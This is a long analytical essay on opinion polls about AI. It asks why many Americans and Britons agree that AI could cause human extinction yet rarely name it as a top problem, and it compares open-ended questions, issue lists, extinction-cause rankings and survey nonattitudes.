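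People used the extra room. The individual categories add up to a little over 400%, so the average respondent counted in about four of them. Gallup's categories added up to 143% in the same month. If people had simply given about three times as many answers on every subject, every category would have been about three times as large. A category that grew more than that must be one that many people care about but don't put first.

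| Subject | Gallup, most important problem, December 2025 (%) | AP-NORC, up to five problems, December 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 19 | 44 |
| Crime | 5 | 12 |
| Unemployment and jobs | 3 | 14 |
| Education | 1 | 16 |
| Taxes | 1 | 13 |
| Environment and climate change | 1 | 12 |
| Technology | 1 | 3 |

Education, taxes and the environment were as rare as technology in Gallup (2026), at 1% each. When people could name five problems, more than a tenth named each of those three. Many Americans evidently consider education or the climate an important problem, but not the most important one. Technology rose from 1% to 3%, about what one would expect from the larger number of answers alone. Rounding makes the exact ratios uncertain, because Gallup's 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. But even at the extremes, technology's share grew at most sevenfold, while education's grew at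 least tenfold.

The two questions differ in ways that could favor some subjects. AP-NORC asked what the government should be working on, which brings schools and taxes to mind. Someone who is frightened of AI but thinks Washington can't do anything about it might leave it out. But AP-NORC mentioned the world's problems as well as those of the United States, which should have made people more likely to name a danger that threatens everyone. The category that named AI also covered social media, so some of the 27 people may have been parents worried about their children's phones. A few AI answers may also have been put under "other domestic issues", which had answers from another 17% of respondents, although there was less reason to put them there when another category named AI.

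AP-NORC interviewed people from its AmeriSpeak panel, a probability sample, online and by telephone. It reported a margin of error of 4 points for a share near 50%, which implies a margin of about 1.4 points for a share of 3%. So perhaps 2% to 4% of Americans would have listed technology among five problems for the government to work on.

Six weeks before that survey, 53% of adults had told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The two pollsters interviewed different people, but if both results are roughly right, about half the country would say that AI is likely to destroy humanity and then leave it off a list of five problems. Some of those people may have thought the danger too distant for a list about 2026, but it is hard to believe that most of them held the view firmly. A person who really expected AI to kill everyone, and thought that a government might prevent it, would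 surely list it among five problems.

An issue can rank much higher when the pollster gives people a fixed list. Only 3% named healthcare as the most important problem in September 2026, but it was one of the three leading issues when Gallup asked voters about a set of issues before the midterms (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

### The same kind of question in 107 countries

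Americans may be an exception because so many of them name their own government as the problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup asked people in 107 countries an open-ended question about the most important national problem, interviewing about 1,000 people aged 15 or older in each country between March and October 2025. Politics came first in only nine countries, including the United States, and Taiwan was the only place where a significantly higher share named it than in the United States.

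Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy was the most common answer in 71 of 107 countries. Gallup sorted the answers into 12 broad categories, and the four most common were the economy (a median of 23% across countries), work and employment (10%), politics and government (8%), and safety and security (7%). Technology was not among the four, even though Gallup's announcement opens by listing "technological disruption" among the things governments have to confront.

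The study sorts answers from the whole world into 12 categories, so an answer about AI is even less likely to appear separately than in the monthly American question. Someone who fears losing a job to a machine would very likely count under work. Gallup found that worries about work went beyond unemployment to the quality and stability of jobs, and some of those worries could involve AI. The results therefore can't show how many people worldwide named AI. But they make it unlikely that American politics alone explains the low American figure, because technology was not a leading answer in countries where people complain much less about their government.

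## Polls that ask people to pick or rate AI in a list of issues

In polls that give people a list of issues including AI, the share who choose AI ranges from 1% to about 40%. Most of that variation comes from how strictly the question makes people choose between issues.

### Rating issues one at a time

In an October 2026 poll, AP-NORC asked people whether each issue was important to their vote, so they could choose AI without giving up any other issue. EconoTimes reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. These shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues.

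The 35% probably describes the survey's 925 registered voters, although EconoTimes presents it as a result for all 1,119 adults. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives all-adult figures from the same survey that are one to three points lower, such as 66% for health care and 62% for the war.

A third of voters is a low score on this kind of question. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey from the same weeks in which 62% of registered voters called education very important to their vote, slightly more than the 59% for immigration, though few people would say the 2026 midterms were about education. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate ten issues. Climate change came last, even though 40% called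 it very important.

Gallup's usual question about congressional elections lets people rate each issue as extremely, very, moderately or not that important. According to EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters in October 2026 rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Saad reports that the war was among the three leading issues, along with the economy and health care. The 30% excludes everyone who answered "very", so it is arguably a stronger result than AP-NORC's 35%.

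Gallup's result is about data centers, though, and a voter may object to their noise, water use or effect on electricity prices without having an opinion about the software running inside. The question also doesn't show which side people are on, since someone who wants the construction jobs could call the issue extremely important too. Most voters are probably opponents: Kiley and colleagues found that 61% dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, and 8% like them.

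AP-NORC has also asked what Congress should work on. *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next session. About the same share said so of investigating the Trump administration, compared with seven in ten for ending the war and about eight in ten for lowering the cost of living. A month earlier, about eight in ten adults had told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The share was about half as large when AP-NORC asked about the next session's work instead of a general goal, though some people may want human control and doubt that a new law would achieve it.

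### Choosing one or two

The polling firm Echelon Insights asks voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list, and then the second biggest. In June 2026, 1% chose AI first and 3% chose it second (Echelon Insights, 2026). Puck (2026), a news outlet, published identical figures for June, so both sources report the same survey. In Puck's results for other months, the share choosing AI first or second was 3% in April and 4% in both May and July.

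The table below sets July's choices beside the ratings that voters gave a few months later.

| Issue | Important to vote, fall 2026 (%) | Source of the rating | One of the two biggest issues, July 2026 (%) | Biggest issue, July 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 84 | AP-NORC, via EconoTimes | 45 | 29 |
| Democracy | 73 | Kiley and colleagues | 19 | 10 |
| Health care | 69 | AP-NORC, via EconoTimes | 13 | 5 |
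| Education | 62 | Kiley and colleagues | 2 | 1 |
| Immigration | 59 | Kiley and colleagues | 18 | 10 |
| AI | 35 | AP-NORC, via EconoTimes | 4 | 2 |

All six issues lose support when people have to choose between them. The cost of living falls to about half its original share, AI to about a ninth and education to about a thirtieth. A small share in the last two columns therefore shows that few people put an issue near the top, but is weak evidence of how many care about it. More voters pick AI than education when they can pick only two issues, although far more rate education as important. Fewer people seem to be concerned about AI than about schools, but a larger share of those who are seem to rank it first or second.

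Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in contested House districts on May 5–14 to choose the one issue Congress should make its top priority. AI and housing each got 1%, and the conflict with Iran got 2%, a few months into the fighting. Since even a war got only 2% on a long list of issues, the 1% for AI is poor evidence that voters are indifferent to it.

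A list might raise AI's share by reminding people of it or by letting them choose more than one answer. Four results allow a rough comparison between lists and open-ended questions, though the open-ended results are for technology in general rather than AI.

| | Usually one answer | Several answers |
|---|---|---|
| In people's own words | Gallup, July 2026: under 0.5% | AP-NORC, December 2025: 3% |
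| From a list | Puck, July 2026: 2% | AP-NORC, October 2026, via EconoTimes: 35% |

Mentioning AI without letting people give several answers raises the share who name it to only about 2%. Letting them give five answers without mentioning AI raises it to 3%. The share reaches 35% only when the pollster does both. The polls aren't strictly comparable, because AP-NORC capped the number of answers in December but not in October, and the polls are up to ten months apart. But the jump is too large for those differences to explain much of it. Apparently about a third of voters will agree that AI matters to their vote if someone mentions it and they don't have to pass over another issue to choose it, but almost none of them name it otherwise.

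Lists can also raise AI's share by leaving out other answers. Gallup had 48 named categories in September, many for complaints that no list would include. Puck's list had 16 issues, and only 3% of voters chose "something else" as the biggest. People whose own answer is missing mostly settle for one the pollster offers, and a few of them presumably choose AI.

AI's rank depends on how finely a pollster divides the other issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research, the firm of the data analyst David Shor, placed AI 29th among 39 issues. Gizmodo leads with the issues AI had overtaken, which include guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. AI had also gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. But gas prices and child care are parts of the cost of living, which is far ahead of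 AI when a poll lists it as one issue. Splitting a broad issue into narrower ones gives AI more issues it can outrank. A rank also shows only the order, so the 29th issue could be just behind the 20th or far below it.

Puck's July results partly match Blue Rose's. AI ranked above abortion and gun rights (2% each) but below the environment and climate change (6%).

Changes to other pollsters' issue questions make Blue Rose's finding about AI's rise harder to check. Echelon Insights offered 15 issues in March 2026 and 16 from April, and adding an issue takes answers from the others. According to YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, the pollster used to have people rate every issue and then choose among those they had rated equally important. In June 2025 it began showing people all the issues at once. A change in any issue's share between polls taken before and after the switch could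 therefore come from the new format.

Congressional aides seem to expect voters to give AI low priority, as the stricter lists show. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Only 6% named "artificial intelligence/data centers", with almost no difference between the parties. Aides with this view have little reason to tell members of Congress that AI will lose them votes.

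### Whether belief in extinction makes people prioritize AI

These lists can't show whether people who expect AI to end humanity rank it higher than people who don't, because that requires asking the same people both questions. The Argument did so in a poll of 3,008 voters. By Jain's figures, 27% called extinction likely, 6% made AI one of their top two issues, and about 2% did both.

Dividing the 2% by the 27% gives the rate at which believers ranked AI highly. The other 4% of voters who ranked AI highly came from the 73% who did not call extinction likely:

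$$\frac{2}{27} \approx 7.4\% \qquad\qquad \frac{6-2}{100-27} = \frac{4}{73} \approx 5.5\%$$

In round numbers, 60 of 810 believers and 120 of 2,200 other voters chose AI as a top issue, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. The margin of sampling error for that difference would be 2.0 points in a simple random sample, and weighting makes it wider, so the result is consistent with belief making no difference.

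Rounding adds a lot of uncertainty, because the 2% is the difference between two rounded numbers. The 27% could be 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% who called extinction likely without making AI a top issue could be 24.5% to 25.5%, so between 1% and 3% did both. If 1% did both, about 4% of believers ranked AI highly, compared with up to 7.5% of other voters. If 3% did, the shares are 11% and as little as 3.4%. Given rounding alone, believers could be anywhere from half as likely as other voters to prioritize AI to three times as likely. Jain calls the 25% "exactly one-quarter", and if he means that literally, between 6% and 9% of believers ranked AI highly.

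Ignoring sampling error, any combination of these figures implies that at least 89% of the voters who said extinction was likely did not put AI in their top two issues.

The limit of two choices partly explains this. If someone's belief moved AI from tenth place to fourth in their own ranking, the poll would not detect the change. If The Argument had asked the same people to rate AI's importance, as AP-NORC did, believers might well have given it higher ratings than others did. But because the limit applied to everyone, it is a better explanation for why few people in either group chose AI than for why the two groups' results were so similar.

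How firmly people held the belief also matters. Suppose only one in five of those who said "likely" firmly expected extinction, and the rest chose AI as a top issue as often as other voters did. For the whole group's rate to be 7.4%, about 15% of the firm believers would have to have chosen AI. That would be nearly three times the rate among other voters, but the other 85% of firm believers would still have named two other issues.

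Even if real, an effect of this size would hardly matter for the public as a whole. If belief caused the entire 1.9-point gap, a ten-point rise in the share who call extinction likely would add 0.2 points to the share who make AI a top issue, or about 0.8 points with the most favorable rounding. Echelon Insights and Puck publish whole percentages, so a ten-point rise in belief might not change their figures for AI.

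Jain suggests that the danger will seem theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He points out that voters in the same poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two he considers most exposed to AI. This fits his explanation, although Americans have worried about factory jobs for decades and may want to protect them regardless of AI. If he is right, people could quickly start to prioritize AI once it harmed them. He compares this to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, which was unpopular in advance but hurt Republicans much more in 2022 than earlier polls had suggested. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make people prioritize AI.

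The comparison with abortion is weaker for extinction. People affected by the end of abortion rights could then vote on the issue, but voters could respond to an AI crisis only if it fell short of extinction. They might then draw conclusions only about the harm they had just seen.

### What "AI" means on a list

The Argument's poll also gives the best available indication of why people choose AI from a list. About two thirds of the voters who made AI a top issue did not call extinction likely. Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 85%, so concern about extinction can't fully explain their choice and probably isn't the main reason for it. At most about 3% of all voters both called extinction likely and made AI a top issue, and some of them may have chosen AI mainly out of concern for their jobs.

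Blue Rose's other questions were about work. According to Gizmodo, nearly four in five people were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and about as many were concerned that young people are finding fewer opportunities because of it. Asked to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for American companies to outcompete other countries, nearly 60% chose help for workers. Blue Rose suggested these worries to people, so the results are no better than agreement with an extinction statement as a guide to what people would bring up themselves. But they do show that concern about jobs is widespread enough that it could explain why many people pick AI from a list.

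Data centers may account for others. EconoTimes reports that 72% of adults in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll opposed building one in their community, and 21% supported it. Candidates used the issue too. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, ran an advertisement calling his opponent, Jon Husted, the "face of data centers". Desjardins and Anderson, in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, describe opposition as uniting voters who disagree on much else. An Ohioan who had just seen Brown's advertisement might well choose "AI" in a poll, as might a parent whose child spends the evening talking to a chatbot.

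As with Gallup's categories, people with everyday concerns about AI can pick jobs or the cost of living instead. Someone afraid of extinction has no such alternative on a list, except perhaps national security. So a list probably undercounts people with everyday worries about AI more than people who fear extinction. That makes it even harder to read AI's 4% as a sign of hidden alarm about extinction.

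Voters who choose AI from a list of issues may also not know which candidate to support because of it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July 2026 that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on policies to deal with AI, which may have left many of the 35% who called AI important to their vote without a clear choice.

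## How people rank AI among threats to humanity and explain their worries

People who fear extinction from AI can choose it from a list of extinction threats without passing over issues such as rent and health care, as they might have to on a list of political issues. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adult citizens which causes were most likely to lead to human extinction and let them select up to three. Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% a meteor or asteroid. The share choosing "Robots / artificial intelligence" was 16%, about the same as for a volcano or tsunami (15%) and slightly more than for a religious apocalypse (12%). In a YouGov survey of several countries, the share choosing AI ranged from 9% to 16%.

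Two months before the American poll, 43% of Americans had told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Even if everyone who picked AI from the list shared that concern, that leaves 27% of Americans who were concerned about extinction from AI but did not count it among the three most likely causes.

### Concerned about AI, but not listing it

Suppose a retired nurse thinks humanity has a 6% chance of dying out this century from nuclear war, 5% from a pandemic, 4% from climate change and 3% from AI. A 3% chance of everyone dying is reason enough for concern, but because AI is fourth on her list, YouGov's results would not distinguish her from someone who thinks AI is harmless.

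In an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults which of five threats was most likely to cause human extinction. An estimated 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war, 27% for climate change, 9% for an asteroid and 8% for a pandemic. But 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, so at least 18% held that view while considering something else more likely. The pollsters noted that AI might be many people's second choice, which the question didn't measure. In the same month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

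A limit of three choices should make less difference than a limit of one, and many people in YouGov's 2025 poll chose fewer than three causes. All the choices add up to 208% of the sample, and 90% named at least one cause, so those people chose about 2.3 causes on average. If they had all chosen three, the total would have been 270%. Each of them left at most two choices unused, so the 62-point gap means that at least 31% of the sample chose only one or two causes. At most 16% can have picked AI, so at least 15% could have added AI to their choices but didn't.

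A change in British opinion also suggests that people could have named more causes of extinction than they did. In January 2022, 43% of Britons named nuclear war as one of the likeliest causes. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that 61% did, while the shares naming other causes barely changed. Many people had evidently added nuclear war without dropping another cause, and they could have added AI just as easily if they had thought it a leading one.

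Limiting how many threats people can choose probably affects Democrats' answers more, because many of them choose climate change. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats picked it, compared with 12% of Republicans. Fewer Democrats than Republicans picked AI (12% compared with 18%), but the difference could be chance, because the poll included only 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans. Rethink Priorities had found a similar pattern in April 2023, when 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans ranked AI first. However, a year after its 2025 poll, YouGov found that liberals were much more concerned than conservatives that AI would end humanity.

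Something similar may have happened in Britain. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) found that voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. Elsey and Moss had no firm explanation, but suggested that because these voters named climate change less often, they had room to name a less obvious risk.

People may also want their government to prepare for a danger that they don't rank among the most likely. In early 2022, YouGov found that 16% of Britons listed the bees dying out as a likely cause of extinction and 72% wanted preparations for it. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 17% listed AI and 64% wanted the government to develop realistic contingency plans for it. Respondents could ask for plans for as many dangers as they liked.

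The share of Britons choosing AI as a cause of extinction was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. It rose by ten points over the next 15 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. However, the share expecting an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten, as in the year before. AI can apparently move up a ranking of extinction causes without people thinking extinction is more likely, so a rise of this kind does not by itself show that people have become more afraid.

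### Naming AI without a list

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI, asks people to list, in order of probability, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but considers "technology" too vague.

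The Observatory recruits Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In its first survey, in December 2022, 7% named AI. The share was 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. If each survey had 300 respondents, 24% is about 72 people, with a margin of error of 4.8 points. With samples that size, chance could easily produce a difference of 6.3 points between surveys, which is less than the latest rise of nine points but more than the rise from 12% to 15%.

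The Observatory asks about extinction without mentioning AI, so these answers are unprompted only in their choice of AI. It also asks for three causes, so someone who hasn't thought about extinction in years has to come up with something and may write "robots" because of a film. A person who names AI has connected it with extinction without being given the link, which agreement with an extinction statement can't show. But they might not think of extinction if a pollster asked them about AI or the country's problems.

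Readers of the Observatory's results objected to calling this "awareness". They argued that people may know the arguments about AI but consider three other causes likelier, so the surveys may undercount awareness. They also argued that a place in someone's top three reveals little about how probable they think the event is. The Observatory's author accepted both points but doubted that either made much difference, because most people find extinction almost absurd and very few seriously worry about three other causes of it.

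Elsey and Moss's survey gives reason to doubt that reply. They asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same question in the summer of 2024, and 1,302 of them gave exactly three causes. An estimated 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. People can write down three causes without seriously worrying about any of them, but the same is true of those who write "AI".

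Another reader thought that if a quarter of Americans put AI in their top three, the work of raising awareness was nearly done. The Observatory's author called the method rough and said that some participants did not take the questions seriously and others contradicted themselves. The author did not find the 24% very meaningful on its own and put more weight on the rise. That seems right if Prolific's users have not changed much since 2022.

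| Survey | Question | AI (%) | Climate change (%) | Nuclear war (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | One cause from a list | 4 | 27 | 42 |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Up to three from a list | 17 | 38 | 55 |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Up to three from a list | 16 | 34 | 55 |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, July–August 2024 | Three in people's own words | 9 | 58 | 42 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, US, latest | Three in people's own words | 24 | – | – |

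In Britain, taking away the list cut AI's share roughly in half, from 17% to 9%, while climate change rose from 38% to 58%. Climate change may have gained because nearly everyone in the later survey gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents mostly gave about two. The extra answers should have helped AI too, which makes its fall more striking. Elsey and Moss offered two explanations, which they called speculative. People may find extinction from AI plausible when someone suggests it but not think of it themselves. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that is weaker when a pollster has listed it.

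In April 2023, Rethink Priorities looked for signs that people were embarrassed to admit they thought AI could cause extinction. It asked people to estimate how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who gave that answer for themselves. Some people may have attributed to others a belief they did not want to admit to, or they may have overestimated how worried others were. The poll results are consistent with both explanations.

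In the table, 24% of American respondents named AI unprompted in the Observatory's survey, while 16% picked it from YouGov's list. This is the opposite of what we would expect, since recognizing AI on a list should be easier than thinking of it. The number of answers people gave could explain much of the difference. If YouGov's respondents had used all three choices and distributed the extra ones in the same proportions, about 21% would have picked AI. The Observatory also recruited through Prolific, and people who take paid studies online may hear more about AI than most Americans do. Elsey and Moss used Prolific too, but they weighted their sample to match the British population and presented this as an improvement on the Observatory's earlier work. The 24% is therefore not a sound basis for concluding that a quarter of Americans connect AI with extinction.

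### The reasons people give

Pollsters can also ask people about AI and see whether they bring up extinction. The best evidence of this kind comes from a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 of the people who gave those ratings to state their main reason in their own words, and sorted the replies.

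The table shows the largest categories. The last column shows Pew's figures multiplied by 57%, to estimate the share of all adults who would both rate the risks as high and give that reason.

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Of those asked (%) | Of all adults (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections | 27 | 15 |
| Makes information less accurate | 18 | 10 |
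| Concerns over human control of AI | 17 | 10 |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11 | 6 |
| Job loss | 9 | 5 |
| Distrust of AI or tech companies | 9 | 5 |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5 | 3 |
| No answer | 16 | 9 |

Pew's code frame has no category for extinction. The closest is "AI taking over", which makes up 9 of the 17 percentage points for human control, or about 5% of all adults. The other 8 points come from "No control over AI", which covers much more than extinction. To illustrate the whole theme, Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a man in his sixties who feared that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried about the resulting upheaval, a concern legislators also have about many other new technologies.

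Pew may have put a few answers about extinction in other categories, such as "Concerns about safety" (2%) or "Other" (6%). Adding both to the entire control category gives 25% of those asked, or about 14% of all adults. The real share must be well below this upper limit. By comparison, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026 that they were concerned about a threat to human survival.

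Pew's wording probably discouraged answers about extinction. Pew asked about risks "for society as a whole", which brings to mind schools and elections more than extinction, and asked only for the main reason. Someone who expects AI to make children lazy and also thinks it might kill them may have written about laziness because they already see it at home.

These results don't support the idea that people mainly fear for their jobs either. Respondents mentioned job loss no more often than "AI taking over", and they mentioned dependence on AI or mental laziness, at 22%, far more often than both. Yet when YouGov asked about jobs two months later, 62% of Americans expected AI to eliminate more than it created. So with jobs, as with extinction, more people agree with a concern when a pollster suggests it than raise it themselves, and hardly anyone concludes from this that Americans don't really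 believe AI will eliminate jobs.

When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 for their first thoughts on AI, 52% mentioned everyday implications, such as its effects on jobs and society, while 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential.

### Sixteen concerns side by side

Pew's respondents mostly gave one reason each, so its results can't show how strongly they felt about other concerns. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study that measured the strength of 16 concerns about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third and job losses fourth. The gradual handing over of control to AI ranked seventh, and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans in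 all domains) ranked thirteenth.

Superintelligence ranked 13th out of 16 items, but its average rating was still above 2, which stood for "somewhat concerned". Every other item except the suffering of AI systems themselves also averaged above 2. Many neighboring items had ratings too close together for their order to mean much.

People who were more concerned about one danger, such as deepfakes, also tended to be more concerned about the others, even one as different as superintelligence. Each of the 16 concerns was positively correlated with every other, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Part of this may reflect how people use rating scales, since some choose high numbers for any question. But if it reflects a general unease about AI, someone who becomes angrier about AI in schools could also become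 more likely to agree with a statement about extinction, without having learned or thought anything new about extinction.

The study also tested whether more information raised concern. About half of the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each item, and the others also saw a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence explained why such a system might resist being switched off and ended with the possible "end of all life on earth". Average concern across the 16 items was only 0.14 points higher among participants who saw the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. But a few paragraphs in a survey are a weak test of what months of news might do, and many participants may already have known the arguments.

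### Why some people reject the extinction statement

After finding that 26% of Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Rethink Priorities put the statement to 1,101 new respondents in 2023 and asked them to explain their answers. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, analyzes the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

The most common theme, in 36% of these explanations, was that other problems mattered more. In 23.4%, people said AI would not cause extinction, and in 21.6%, that it was not a threat yet. Themes could overlap, and 7.9% mentioned both other priorities and the lack of an immediate threat. Smaller groups thought people would keep AI under control (8.8%), stressed its benefits (8.8%), considered it incapable of such harm (5%) or blamed science fiction (2.9%).

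Most of these people disagreed without saying that AI couldn't end humanity. The themes of no extinction, human control, incapability and science fiction together covered at most about 40% of the explanations. The rest mainly objected to the sentence's claim about priorities. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Many brought up climate change, which, unlike nuclear war, the sentence does not mention. Among younger respondents, 43.3% pointed to other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older ones.

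Some people reject a statement about extinction from AI when it is about priorities, because they believe other problems are more important. The same belief would keep them from naming AI when asked what the most important problem is.

Rethink Priorities did not weight these results to match the population. It also cautioned that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones afterward. The objection that AI is not a threat yet is now the most outdated. One respondent wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", but AI has improved so much since 2023 that fewer people would probably give that reason today.

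### How much people worry from day to day

In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In the same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. If both results are right, at least 18% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI but worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

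Rethink Priorities had no figures for how much people worried about other things. Most Americans probably don't worry about nuclear war for much of the day either, even though they put it at the top of every list of extinction causes. So we can't conclude from the 72% that people take AI less seriously than other distant dangers.

People may also worry about AI's effects on the world without worrying much about its effects on their own lives. In Clearer Thinking's study, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for its effects on themselves. Similarly, 62% of people in the YouGov poll expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, while 22% of employed people were very or fairly worried about their current job.

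In the 2023 poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it in daily life, and this link was stronger than the one between daily worry and expecting extinction within 50 years. Rethink Priorities suggested that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, and may feel that they can do something about job loss. It also noted that "more harm than good" covers extinction along with every other harm, which would make the link stronger whatever people feared. If the relationship still held in 2025, Americans could have become more worried about AI because more of them expected harm in general, even if belief in extinction had stayed the same.

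## Why people agree with statements they would not raise themselves

Survey researchers knew long before anyone polled about AI that people will endorse ideas they would never have brought up, and they have offered four explanations. People may have no opinion and answer anyway, form an opinion from whatever the question brings to mind, say yes out of habit, or hold a real opinion that they don't consider important. All four explanations can apply to the same question, each to different people.

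### Answering without an opinion

Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and repeated many of their policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. In 1964 he concluded that many of them had no opinion on the matter. An answer given on the spot by someone with no prior opinion is called a nonattitude.

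Suppose a share *s* of people hold a firm view and never change it, while everyone else tosses a coin each time. The share who take the same side twice is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.65, \quad\text{so}\quad s = 0.30$$

On that assumption, 30% of voters had a real opinion on a typical question and 70% were guessing.

*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, explains why Converse rejected the idea that people had changed their minds. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did, although four years should have changed more minds than two. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the coin-tossing model fit the data almost perfectly. Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson later reanalyzed the interviews and attributed more of the inconsistency to the questions. Someone with a steady but moderate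 view can easily agree with a vague statement one year and disagree with it the next.

George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, avoided that dispute by asking about a law that didn't exist. According to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a third of respondents took a firm position on whether to repeal the "Public Affairs Act of 1975". The survey methodologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but extremely obscure bills and, by Smith's account, got opinions from 26% to 31% of a national sample. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, only about one in ten gave one.

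British results are similar. In *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones reports that YouGov found 9% of Britons wanted to repeal Bishop's imaginary law and 9% wanted to keep it. American researchers had found such answers most common among less educated people, but Sturgis and Smith did not find this in Britain (*Fictitious Issues Revisited*, 2010).

Many of the people who gave an opinion had a reason for it. One of Schuman and Presser's obscure bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation. Smith explains that many respondents assumed from its name that it would fight inflation, and supported it because they wanted inflation to fall.

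Random answers pull results toward 50%, so they make a large majority look smaller than it is. If a third of Quinnipiac's respondents in September 2026 had answered at random, they would have added 16 or 17 points to each side, and about 84% of the others would have had to be concerned to produce the total of 73%. People who infer what a question is about are a bigger problem for extinction statements, because they can work out that the end of humanity would be bad without knowing anything about AI. If a third of the sample did that and all said they were concerned, the other concerned respondents would make up only 40% of the sample.

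Unlike an imaginary law, AI is something respondents can know about. In a survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025), majorities claimed a basic or working knowledge of it, though few claimed to know a lot. The extinction debate reached many more people in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, drew over 110 million views on X. Some users must have seen the post several times, so the number of people who saw it is smaller than the number of views. Still, far fewer Americans can have first heard of the idea from a poll that month than in April 2023.

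Like Converse's interviews, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same people the same questions more than once. It surveyed 1,241 adults in February or March and again in June or July. Excluding the 12% who were unsure or gave no answer at least once, their two answers about AI's likely impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.55 for answers about building data centers nearby.

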